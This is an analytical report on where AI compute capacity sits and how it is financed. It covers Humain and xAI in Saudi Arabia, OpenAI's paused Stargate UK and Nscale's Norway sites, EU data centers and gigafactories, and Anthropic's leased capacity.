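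When *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) described the plan a few days later, the companies had not revealed a location. No location, construction contract or opening date seems to have become public since. Bloomberg's September 2026 review of Gulf projects gave updates on Amazon's and Microsoft's Saudi plans but did not mention xAI's. Tenders, grid contracts or satellite images would probably reveal the construction of a 500 MW campus, though the project could be moving ahead without publicity.

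Humain's financial ties to xAI have advanced further than construction of the Saudi site. According to the anonymous site vision2030.pages.dev, Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, and its stake became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged. If so, Humain has a financial interest in xAI's success whether or not the Saudi site goes ahead.

### Export licenses

On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce licensed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements. This appears to be Humain's only public license, and its terms match those of G42's first license. According to Techstrong IT, Humain was able to begin importing these chips by August 2026.

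These chips would need about 72 MW, the same as G42's allowance, and would provide about 89,000 H100e. Both figures would double if the department was counting two-processor modules. Either way, the license covers less than 1% of the computing capacity that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The Vera Rubin phase of the October 2026 plan could use up the whole allowance. Epoch AI's estimate for Shackelford implies 2,600 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 70 MW would provide about 182,000 H100e, which is twice the licensed amount on the first reading and slightly above it on the second. Humain or its customers will therefore probably need more licenses by mid-2027.

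Saudi Arabia has not received the easier treatment that the UAE got in July 2026. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a consulting firm, told Fortune that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. The sale of 49% of Humain to Aramco did not help with that, because the Saudi state also controls Aramco.

### Financing

Humain raised or sought money from four main sources in 2026:

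- Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during the year, along with AI and computing assets.
- In September, Humain was seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data center fund.
- A state infrastructure fund signed two loans in November worth up to $667 million.
- The company began preparing to sell shares to the public, which its chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to do in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

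According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), Humain's loans include up to $293 million for chips with about 25 MW of IT power and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually support 1 GW. Grid connections take a long time to build, so it makes sense to start early. But the state is financing 40 times as much grid capacity as chip capacity, and most of the tenants who would use it have yet to sign.

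If Humain raises the full $2.5 billion and draws all of both loans, it will have about $5.8 billion, including Aramco's cash. At Abilene's estimated cost of $38 million per megawatt, including chips, this would pay for around 150 MW. The full 6 GW would cost almost $230 billion. Tenants and partners may pay for a large part of that, and Blackstone's data center company AirTrunk plans to invest about $3 billion initially. Even so, Humain's plan depends on money it does not yet have.

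### How much is running today

No reliable figure exists for AI capacity in Saudi Arabia. Articles about the country's AI plans often cite 467 MW, but that figure covers data centers of all kinds. Hancock dates it to the first quarter of 2026, based on official Saudi data. The summary above Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (2026) gives the same number for early 2023, probably by mistake, since capacity was only 68 MW in 2021.

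The export license limits Humain's imports of American chips to roughly 72 MW, or 144 MW on the two-processor reading, unless Humain has received other licenses. It has probably imported much less, because it was still arranging loans for 25 MW of chips in November. There may also be older chips outside the license, and other organizations may have imported their own. For example, vision2030.pages.dev lists 19,000 inference chips from the American company Groq in Dammam.

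None of the 39 running sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 table was in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI misses many foreign sites, so this is only weak evidence that the country had none running, but a Saudi campus with hundreds of megawatts of AI chips would have been hard to overlook.

### Whether a frontier developer depends on Saudi capacity

No frontier developer appears to depend on Saudi Arabia today. xAI has no known chips there, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among Humain's announced tenants. The unnamed American customer could be a frontier developer, but its 50 MW would be about 1% of OpenAI's forecast capacity for the end of 2026.

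The xAI project could change this, but only for xAI. At 500 MW, it would have 40% of the power Colossus 2 in Tennessee already had in November 2026. Losing the Saudi site would harm xAI, but the company would still have its larger American sites.

The chips known to be in use mainly serve Humain's own cloud customers. Some newer agreements are also regional, such as the one the French developer Mistral (2026) announced in August to support "sovereign AI" in Saudi Arabia and the Middle East. But the plans go beyond local and regional inference. Together AI wants to sell Saudi computing capacity in Europe and Africa, and both its data center and the AMD cluster are for training as well as inference.

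It is harder to tell how much of this demand would exist without Saudi money. Aramco's venture capital arm led Together AI's $800 million funding round in July 2026, a month before the data center deal, according to Middle East AI News. Humain is also planning a venture fund of at least $10 billion, which Amin has said will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employ staff in the country. Such investments can fill a data center with tenants, but those that came for the funding may leave when their contracts end.

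## Britain and Norway: sites announced for OpenAI and what became of them

OpenAI announced a Stargate project in Norway in July 2025 and another in Britain that September. By mid-April 2026 it had paused the British project and dropped its planned lease in Norway. No construction is known to have started for Stargate UK. The Norwegian campus, near Narvik in the Arctic, is going ahead with Microsoft as the tenant, and the builders expect to finish the first part in 2027. The London neocloud Nscale was OpenAI's partner in both countries and has had trouble opening other sites in both.

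### Nscale's contracts and chips

Nscale began as part of Arkon Energy, an Australian cryptocurrency mining company, and took its present name in May 2024. In September 2026 it filed to sell shares in New York. Its largest shareholder is Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, and Nvidia also owns a stake. Nscale's chips would count as Britain's in a tally by owner, although most of its large projects are in Norway, Portugal and the United States.

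Nscale has signed contracts for far more capacity than it has installed. Its filing lists $103.4 billion of customer commitments (Rijo, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, 2026). Up to $43.8 billion of that would come from Microsoft and up to $44.6 billion from Anthropic, for a campus in West Virginia. At the end of August, only $2.6 billion of the commitments and about 25,000 of the 461,000 contracted chips were active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

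By November Nscale had 50,000 chips running at seven sites, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). That is about as many as Oracle has in a single building at Abilene. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, so it needs lenders and investors to pay for most of what it has promised to build.

### Stargate UK

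OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number could grow to 31,000 over time. This meant OpenAI would consider renting the chips, but Stargate UK was never a firm order. At the same power per chip as Abilene, the first stage would need about 16 MW and the full project about 64 MW, or roughly 1% of OpenAI's forecast capacity for the end of 2026.

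The project was small because OpenAI meant it for a narrow purpose. It wanted to run its models inside Britain for customers who care which country's law applies, such as public services, banks and national security agencies, and cheaper capacity in Texas would not meet that need.

OpenAI named only one location for Stargate UK, Cobalt Park in the North East of England. The park had about 35 MW of data center capacity in April 2026, but Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications for more capacity and no construction under way. OpenAI announced on April 9 that it was pausing the project. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have restarted the project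 by early December 2026.

### Electricity prices and other reasons for the pause

British electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to Readit's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK*. The table shows what a gap of that size would mean for Stargate UK, assuming illustrative prices of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour for an American site and 32 cents for a British one, with the chips using 70% of their maximum power on average. A large customer might negotiate better prices, and cooling would add to the bill in both countries.

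| | 8,000 chips | 31,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 16 MW | 64 MW |
| Electricity used per year | 101 million kWh | 392 million kWh |
| Annual cost at 8 cents per kWh | $8 million | $31 million |
| Annual cost at 32 cents per kWh | $32 million | $125 million |
| Extra cost in Britain | $24 million | $94 million |

The extra $24 million a year in electricity costs for the first stage is about 0.05% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. For the full project, the higher electricity price would add about $470 million over five years. That is roughly a fifth of the $2.4 billion it would cost to build the site and fill it with chips, at Abilene's cost per megawatt. The electricity price is a good reason to build a gigawatt campus somewhere else, but it hardly explains why OpenAI did not rent the first 8,000 chips.

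The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The British government had planned to let AI developers train on copyrighted works, but backed away in March 2026 after protests from musicians and other artists. The retreat could discourage companies from training models in Britain, but it matters much less for Stargate UK, whose stated purpose was to run finished models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that other European countries have similar copyright problems.

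Bloomberg Law links the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before going public. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, made the same point to Computer Weekly and suggested that OpenAI might also be pressing ministers for clearer support. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* adds Nscale's construction delays as a possible cause.

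Spending restraint fits the evidence better than energy prices do. Within a week, it emerged that OpenAI had also failed to sign a lease in Norway, where power is cheap. OpenAI kept adding capacity in the United States, so it was probably cutting the projects it needed least.

### Loughton

Nscale's largest British project is at Loughton in Essex, on the edge of London. Microsoft was to be the main customer and use the site for its Azure cloud service. The site was planned to have 23,040 Nvidia chips and 50 MW by the first quarter of 2027, with room to expand to 90 MW (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*). The chips would provide roughly 58,000 H100e, about a quarter of what Epoch AI expects from the first stage of Stargate UAE.

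Nscale had planning permission and an agreement for a 90 MW grid connection, but early in 2026 it emerged that the site would miss its planned opening late that year. In July, Data Centre Review's *Nscale's £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) reported that the connection would not be ready for the new opening date in 2027 either. Nscale held talks with the American company Bloom Energy about fuel cells, which can generate electricity on site from natural gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. OpenAI's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is to use the same kind of fuel cells on a much larger scale.

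In October Microsoft pulled out. By then the authorities had told Nscale not to expect grid power until the 2030s, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Microsoft has not explained its decision publicly, but the power delay is the obvious reason. Nscale said the delay was a London-wide grid problem that did not affect its other contracts with Microsoft. But weeks later Microsoft declined an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026).

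Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking at other sources of power, but it may struggle to find a new tenant. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* cites an April Bloomberg report that Google would rent the capacity OpenAI had given up in Britain, and places that capacity at Nscale's "London facility". But Stargate UK's only named site was in the North East, and Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, describes Microsoft as Loughton's only publicly announced customer. Google may have agreed to use another site, or the deal may never have been completed.

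### Other British capacity

| Site | Announced scale | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, at Cobalt Park and unnamed sites | 8,000 chips, possibly 31,000 | Paused, with no known construction |
| Loughton, Essex | 23,040 chips and 50 MW, possibly 90 MW | In early construction in April, now without a known tenant or a grid connection before the 2030s |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 chips | Operational |

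Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has been fully operational since 2025. Its Nvidia GH200 chips provide about 5,400 H100e, roughly a quarter of the planned capacity of Stargate UK's first 8,000 chips. It serves researchers, so it does little for the commercial users OpenAI intended to serve.

The British government has also designated AI Growth Zones, where it promises data center developers faster planning decisions and better access to power. Designation does not itself add computing capacity. Cobalt Park is in the North East zone, which centers on North Tyneside and Blyth and was the part of the country most affected by OpenAI's pause. The government wants Britain to have 6 GW of AI-capable data centers by 2030. According to Computer Weekly, that target is out of reach unless operators speed up.

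### Stargate Norway

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a campus with 230 MW of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker were to own it equally and hoped to add 290 MW later. OpenAI would be an "initial offtaker", so it could again decide how much to rent.

The announcement lists Narvik's advantages as abundant hydropower, low prices, a cool climate and existing industry. Cold air reduces the electricity needed for cooling, which leaves more for the chips. Nscale plans to cool the chips with liquid in closed pipes and offer the waste heat to local businesses. Spare computing capacity would go to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and the rest of northern Europe.

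OpenAI was to take about half of the campus, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Microsoft was the more committed customer from early on, so the Stargate name made the project look more like OpenAI's than it was. National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips* reports that by October 2025 Microsoft had a $6.2 billion contract for 52,000 chips in Norway. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, those would need about 107 MW, or nearly half of the campus's power capacity.

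OpenAI and Nscale negotiated but never completed an agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at Narvik, from the newer Vera Rubin generation, starting in 2027. OpenAI told ITPro it was still "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get its computing capacity there through Microsoft.

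The arrangement makes financial sense for OpenAI because any Norwegian capacity it rents through Microsoft can count toward the $250 billion of Azure services it had already promised to buy. A direct lease from Nscale would have been an additional commitment.

### What the change of tenant does to the map

| Way of counting | Plan before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host country | Norway | Norway |
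| Site owner | Nscale and Aker, later Nscale alone | Nscale |
| Tenants | OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Expected users | OpenAI, Microsoft and its customers | Microsoft and its customers, including OpenAI |

The campus is still in Norway, and OpenAI and Microsoft are both American, so counts by host country and by the tenant's home country don't change. Only a count by developer does. Half of 230 MW would have been about 2% of OpenAI's forecast capacity for the end of 2026, and analysts could have assigned it to Norway with some confidence. That capacity now nominally belongs to Microsoft.

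OpenAI may still use the same chips. But Microsoft can run OpenAI's models in many places, and neither company normally publishes which data center runs them, so outsiders will find it harder to tell how much OpenAI depends on Norway. That dependence is probably weaker too, because Microsoft could offer OpenAI capacity elsewhere under the same contract if the Norwegian site failed.

The change of tenant matters more to Nscale, which can borrow more easily against Microsoft's business than against a letter of interest from OpenAI. Within a month of the April agreement, banks had committed $790 million to Narvik. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes the project as a 108 MW data center. Nscale (2026) says the deal includes an option to borrow another $790 million for a further 115 MW, but the lenders have not committed that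 money.

### How much is running in Norway

None of the 100,000 chips promised for the end of 2026 is known to be running at Narvik. In September the contractor Hent had agreements for three buildings totalling 100 MW and planned to finish them in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). That is less than half of the 230 MW and would be about enough for Microsoft's first 52,000 chips, but not for the additional 30,000 as well.

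There is a small chance that some chips started earlier. Nscale (2026) announced in July that a joint company with the Norwegian power producer Nordkraft would begin managing the Narvik data center during 2026. Nscale also opened two sites between the end of August and mid-November. Even if both were in Norway, the 25,000 chips it added company-wide in that time would be a quarter of the number promised for Narvik.

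Nscale's older Norwegian site is at Glomfjord, also in the north. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) described it as a running AI facility with 30 MW of hydropower. A year later, Dina reported that only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW was running at Nscale's flagship site in Norway. The two figures probably refer to different buildings, since Nscale had announced a 30 MW expansion at Glomfjord. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) reported that the expansion was six months late because of a transformer fire, cooling system leaks, local restrictions and slow construction.

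| Site in Norway | Company | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Øvrebø | CoreWeave | 42 MW | Not known |
| Glomfjord, older building | Nscale | Up to 30 MW | Not known |
| Glomfjord, expansion | Nscale | 6.4 MW in October 2026 | 30 MW |
| Narvik | Nscale | None known | 230 MW, possibly 520 MW |

These sites together have roughly 50 to 80 MW running, depending on how much of the older Glomfjord building holds AI chips. That is less than the capacity of one of the eight buildings at Abilene.

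EconoTimes reports that Nscale is building the Glomfjord expansion for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That could bring the site under the November 2026 US rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. At Abilene's ratio, 6.4 MW could power about 3,100 Blackwell chips, roughly ten times the rule's threshold. If ByteDance is already using that many, Nscale may need a license by February 17, 2027, unless the chips are used only for recommending videos or similar work that the rule exempts.

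Power is cheap in Norway, but connecting to the grid can be slow. Nscale wants to build a data center of up to 1 GW at Hemnes, south of Narvik. The queue for grid capacity is full, so other applicants would have to drop out before Nscale could get a connection there, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026). Nscale has also applied for 140 MW at a second site in Narvik municipality. If these applications fail, its growth in Norway will depend mainly on completing the Narvik campus.

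## The European Union: large plans and smaller running sites

The largest AI data centers known to be running in the European Union have tens of megawatts of IT power each. Companies and governments have announced several that would be many times larger, the largest being a 1.4 GW campus in France. The EU also has a program for large AI sites, called AI gigafactories, but it does not appear to have chosen any locations as of early December 2026.

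### What is running

| Site | Host country | Chips | IT power | H100e | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | Germany | About 24,000 | 16 MW (measured use) | 24,000 | Research teams |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | France | Probably 18,000 | About 37 MW | 46,000 | Mistral and its customers |
| Sines | Portugal | Up to about 21,000 | Up to 43 MW | Up to 53,000 | Microsoft |

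**JUPITER** is a public supercomputer at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research center in western Germany. insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025) reports that it has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each is roughly equal to one H100. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* ranks it fifth in the world in November 2026, but the ranking is based on a test of scientific computing, and most companies do not enter their AI data centers. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 60 times JUPITER's capacity, measured in H100 equivalents. JUPITER could train a large model, but 33 teams were among its first users, so no single developer can rely on it.

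The capacity of **Sines** is harder to estimate because its chips are part of a larger contract between Nscale and Microsoft, for about 200,000 Nvidia GB300s in Europe and the United States. Digital Watch's *Dell joins Microsoft and Nscale on hyperscale AI capacity* puts about 104,000 of these in Texas, and Converge Digest lists 23,000 for Loughton in Britain and 52,000 for Narvik in Norway. If the total includes all three sites, about 21,000 remain for Sines. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of running sites gives Portugal less than 1% of 7.7 million H100e, which would be at most 30,000 GB300s.

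The three sites have less than 100 MW between them. Europe 2031 forecasts about 2 GW in the whole of Europe by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. Unless the forecast is too high, most of that capacity must be in data centers that have attracted little attention or are due to open late in the year.

### Mistral's capacity

Mistral, in Paris, is the closest thing the EU has to its own frontier developer. It began buying chips for its own computing service in April 2025, so at the end of 2024 it presumably rented all the computing capacity it used. The first racks arrived in July 2025 and were in production use by February 2026, and the first outside customers followed in March, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*.

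Published chip counts for Bruyères-le-Châtel seem to conflict. In June 2026, Nvidia wrote that 18,000 of its GB200 systems were running in Mistral's first deployment. The law firm Linklaters describes a loan for 13,800 of the newer GB300 chips, which were to bring Mistral's total capacity to 44 MW. The 18,000 probably include the GB300s, since Nvidia had announced in 2025 that the first phase would mix both generations. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, 18,000 chips need about 37 MW of IT power, or 44 MW of facility power with a 20% overhead, which matches Mistral's total. If the two counts were separate, the combined 31,800 chips would need about 65 MW.

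It is less certain that all of them are running. Linklaters expected the GB300s to start in the second quarter of 2026, while Techzine gave the second half of the year. Nvidia's June article described the 44 MW data center as still under construction. If the GB300s had not started, Mistral would have only about 4,200 chips and 9 MW running. They had probably started by December, but Mistral does not appear to have confirmed it.

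With all 18,000 chips, Mistral would have about 46,000 H100e, less than 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It aims for 200 MW across Europe by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030. The next table divides the 2027 target by country, using Mistral's figures where they exist.

| Location | December 2026 | Target for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 44 MW | 54 MW |
| Sweden | 0 | About 40 MW |
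| Not announced | 0 | About 105 MW |
| **Total** | **44 MW** | **200 MW** |

The French increase is a 10 MW cluster at a Digital Realty campus in Paris (Alsop, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*, 2026). The Swedish site is in Borlänge, where Mistral and the data center company EcoDataCenter are investing €1.2 billion and plan to open in 2027 (w.media, *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter invest €1.2 billion in Swedish AI Data Center*, 2026). The 40 MW figure is an estimate, calculated by dividing that sum by Abilene's cost per megawatt. It could easily be too high, because the site will use Vera Rubin chips, which may cost more per megawatt.

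All of Mistral's own capacity is therefore in France for now, though it also uses some in the United States. Since August 2026, its customers have been able to choose whether their requests run in Europe or America. Mistral has not published how much American capacity it uses or who owns it.

Mistral also rents its chips to others, so it does not have the full 44 MW for its own models. Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure, and that Azure customers will be able to use the French data centers. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) adds that Microsoft wants the capacity for AI development as well as cloud services. Counting capacity by tenant would therefore assign part of the EU's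 best-known domestically owned capacity to the United States.

### Planned sites

| Project | Host country | Power | Backers | Expected date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus AI | France | 1.4 GW | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | 2028 | Construction start not confirmed |
| Fluidstack campus | France | 1 GW | Fluidstack, with French government support | First stage in 2026 | Announced, later progress unclear |
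| Sines expansion | Portugal | Gigawatt scale for the largest cluster | Microsoft and Nscale at the first stage | By 2031 | First stage running |
| Munich AI cloud | Germany | About 21 MW (10,000 chips) | Deutsche Telekom, Nvidia | Early 2026 | Opening date has passed |
| Béthune | France | About 240 MW (estimated from cost) | Nebius | End of 2026 | Close to its planned opening |
| Jämsä | Finland | 200 MW | Sesterce, other funders undisclosed | Not public | Early work inside an old paper mill |

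**Campus AI** would have more than 30 times Mistral's present capacity. Governments back two of the four partners, since MGX is an Emirati investment company and Bpifrance is the French public investment bank. The only detailed timetable comes from a thinly sourced article on the website Vucense. According to the article, construction will start in the second half of 2026 and the site will be operating by 2028. At the median pace of similar campuses, 2 to 2.5 years from cleared land to 1 GW, the site could open its first buildings in 2028, but probably not all 1.4 GW.

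**Fluidstack**, the neocloud that owns the chips at Lake Mariner in the United States, announced its French campus in February 2025.

Some well-known projects would add little computing capacity. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced the **Munich** site in November 2025 as a service for European manufacturers. It would have up to 10,000 chips, a fifth of the number in one building at Abilene.

Nebius's data center in **Béthune**, near Lille, may soon be the largest running AI site in the EU. Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*, reports a total investment of €8 billion and an opening at the end of 2026. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, €8 billion would buy about 240 MW of capacity, including chips. Nebius will presumably fill the site in stages, so it may run at much less than that at first.

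The **Jämsä** project matters most for determining which developers depend on Europe. The chief executive of Sesterce, the French company planning it, said the company had signed an agreement with one of two leading AI laboratories but did not name the laboratory. Daily Baltic's *French firm plans 10 billion euro AI data centre in Finland* (2026) reports that Sesterce was still negotiating to buy the site in October. If the deal holds and the customer is American, a frontier developer would have its first large known site in the EU, about the size of the first stage of Stargate UAE.

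Several more plans lack a published size. Scaleway, a French cloud company, wants to install Nvidia chips in Copenhagen and an AMD supercomputer in Sweden (Telecompaper's *Scaleway plans GPU Zone in Denmark and supercomputer in Sweden*). The data center operator Global Switch says it will host one of Europe's largest deployments of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Paris (Telecompaper's *Global Switch announces high-density Nvidia Blackwell deployment in Paris data centre*).

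Europe 2031 forecasts that, if most announced projects go ahead, France will have 37% of Europe's capacity in 2031, and Norway and Germany will have 9% each. France's share would be nearly 8 GW, about 200 times what Mistral has there today. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a few French campuses that are not yet built.

### The AI gigafactories

The European Commission proposed the gigafactories in 2025 as sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, where European companies could train large models. By June 2025 it had received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest. Regulation 2026/150, adopted in early 2026, provides the legal basis for public support. On July 30, 2026, the Commission opened the competition for up to seven sites.

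The program is planned to total about €30 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. But only about €1 billion was committed when the competition opened, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The rest depends on national budgets and on investors who have not yet signed.

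Governments can pay part of a site's cost directly or promise to buy its computing capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) calls such a promise "public money as guaranteed demand". A guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow, but taxpayers then carry some of the risk that too few companies will want the chips.

The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. At Abilene's cost per chip, that would pay for roughly 60,000 to 75,000 Blackwells, well short of 100,000. All seven gigafactories together would cost about as much as Abilene and have a similar amount of power. Building seven sites spreads the money across more member states, but makes it less likely that any one site could train a frontier model.

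A consortium of eight French companies has offered to host a site, and others were presumably preparing bids in the autumn. The Commission does not appear to have named any winners by early December 2026. It wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Stan (2026), *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*. That leaves about 18 months, less than the typical construction time in any of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied. A winner could meet the deadline only by using a site that already has permits and power, or by counting a small first stage as the opening.

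### Slow power connections

One explanation for Europe's small share of world capacity is that data centers there wait too long for electricity. To test how much this matters, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries over twelve years. The model included construction, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time from approval to first operation. They estimated that the data center would be worth about $10 billion over its life in the United States.

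| Change to the American data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a running site of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay still costs far less than a year's revenue, since a late opening mostly postpones that revenue. Electricity takes under 10% of an American AI data center's revenue, so power prices matter less than many politicians assume. Subsidizing them would help a European site less than connecting it to the grid a year earlier.

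The model's estimated time to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The German grid is among Europe's most congested, and some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium. Germany ranked last of the ten countries in value, while Finland, with cheap power and a cool climate, ranked close behind the United States. FW.MEDIA's *En Finlande, GOOGLE sécurise le nucléaire qui alimentera son développement dans l’IA* (2026) reports that Google will invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028 and has secured nuclear power there. The model predicts this kind of choice, although the money is for Google's infrastructure in general.

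The times are rough medians based partly on announced schedules, and they exclude early planning and land permits. Times also vary within a country. Mistral went from approving its project to serving outside customers in eleven months because it used an existing data center. France has identified other sites with power ready, and Europe 2031 suggests reusing old industrial land with large grid connections. The paper mill in Jämsä may be attractive for the same reason.

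### Weak demand and finance

Based on the American figures, Germany's extra 18 months would cut the value of a data center by about 9%. That is a good reason to build in Texas first, but the German site could still be profitable. A 9% loss seems too small to explain by itself why the whole EU has less than 5% of the world's capacity.

The other explanation is that Europe has too few customers and investors for very large sites. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a data center's value by 8.5%, so a modest difference in demand can matter as much as Germany's delays. But the model was built mainly to compare costs and schedules, and it does not measure how much weaker European demand is.

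As part of its financing, Mistral is selling capacity years before building it, as "European Compute Units" that customers can later spend on its services (Mistral AI, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers commit for about five years with no early exit. Of the five founding customers, the Dutch company ASML is also a major investor in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts is a French state institution. Their orders are weaker evidence of ordinary commercial demand than orders from customers with no ties to Mistral or the French state would be.

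The $830 million loan for Mistral's GB300s was the first in Europe in which banks financed AI chips mainly against the project's own income, with only a limited claim on the rest of the company. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion, much of it for data centers, according to Euronews (2026). At Abilene's cost per megawatt, the whole round would pay for about 90 MW, and the full 1 GW would cost about $38 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about 15 times the amount of Mistral's round on computing in 2026.

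Demand may be growing for political reasons. In June 2026 the US government paused foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, and Dastin reports that this made technological independence more urgent in Europe. A company worried about losing access to American models has a reason to pay more for capacity that a European company controls. But Mistral's chips are American, so the US government would still have influence over any expansion.

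Slow grid connections and limited financing probably hold back different companies. Microsoft and Google can pay for almost any site, so their main constraint is how soon it will have power. Mistral found a site quickly and has been limited more by money. *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mistral argued in July 2026 that France should reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms instead of selling it to American ones. Mistral's request is evidence of demand for French sites, but much of that demand comes from American companies that can outbid a European developer.

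## Anthropic: rented capacity, mostly in the United States

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents nearly all of the chips and buildings it uses. All the large running sites that analysts have matched to it are in the United States. Its only foreign contract with a known site and size is for about 121 MW at Tydal in Norway, which would be about 3% of the capacity at its named sites once suppliers deliver all of it. But the named sites account for well under half of the capacity Anthropic has contracted, and the rest could be in any country where its suppliers operate.

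### Total capacity

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not published its total capacity. The best figure for the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, comes from an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100 equivalents by then, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million.

| End of year | Power (GW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.2–0.4 | Spending compared with OpenAI's |
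| 2025 | 1.4 | OpenAI memo |
| 2026 | 5–6 | Outside forecasts |
| 2027 | 9.5 | Press report |
| 2028 | Over 15 | Press report |

The 2024 range is a rough estimate based on cloud spending. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, and 40% of OpenAI's 0.6 GW is 0.24 GW. The ratio was about the same in 2025, but this method would have given 0.8 GW for that year instead of 1.4 GW, so the top of the 2024 range allows for a similar error. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the figures for 2027 and 2028 from The Information.

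### Commitments by supplier

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares in the United States, on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times in November. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That equals about 5% of the $8.9 billion it recorded as computing and infrastructure expense. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

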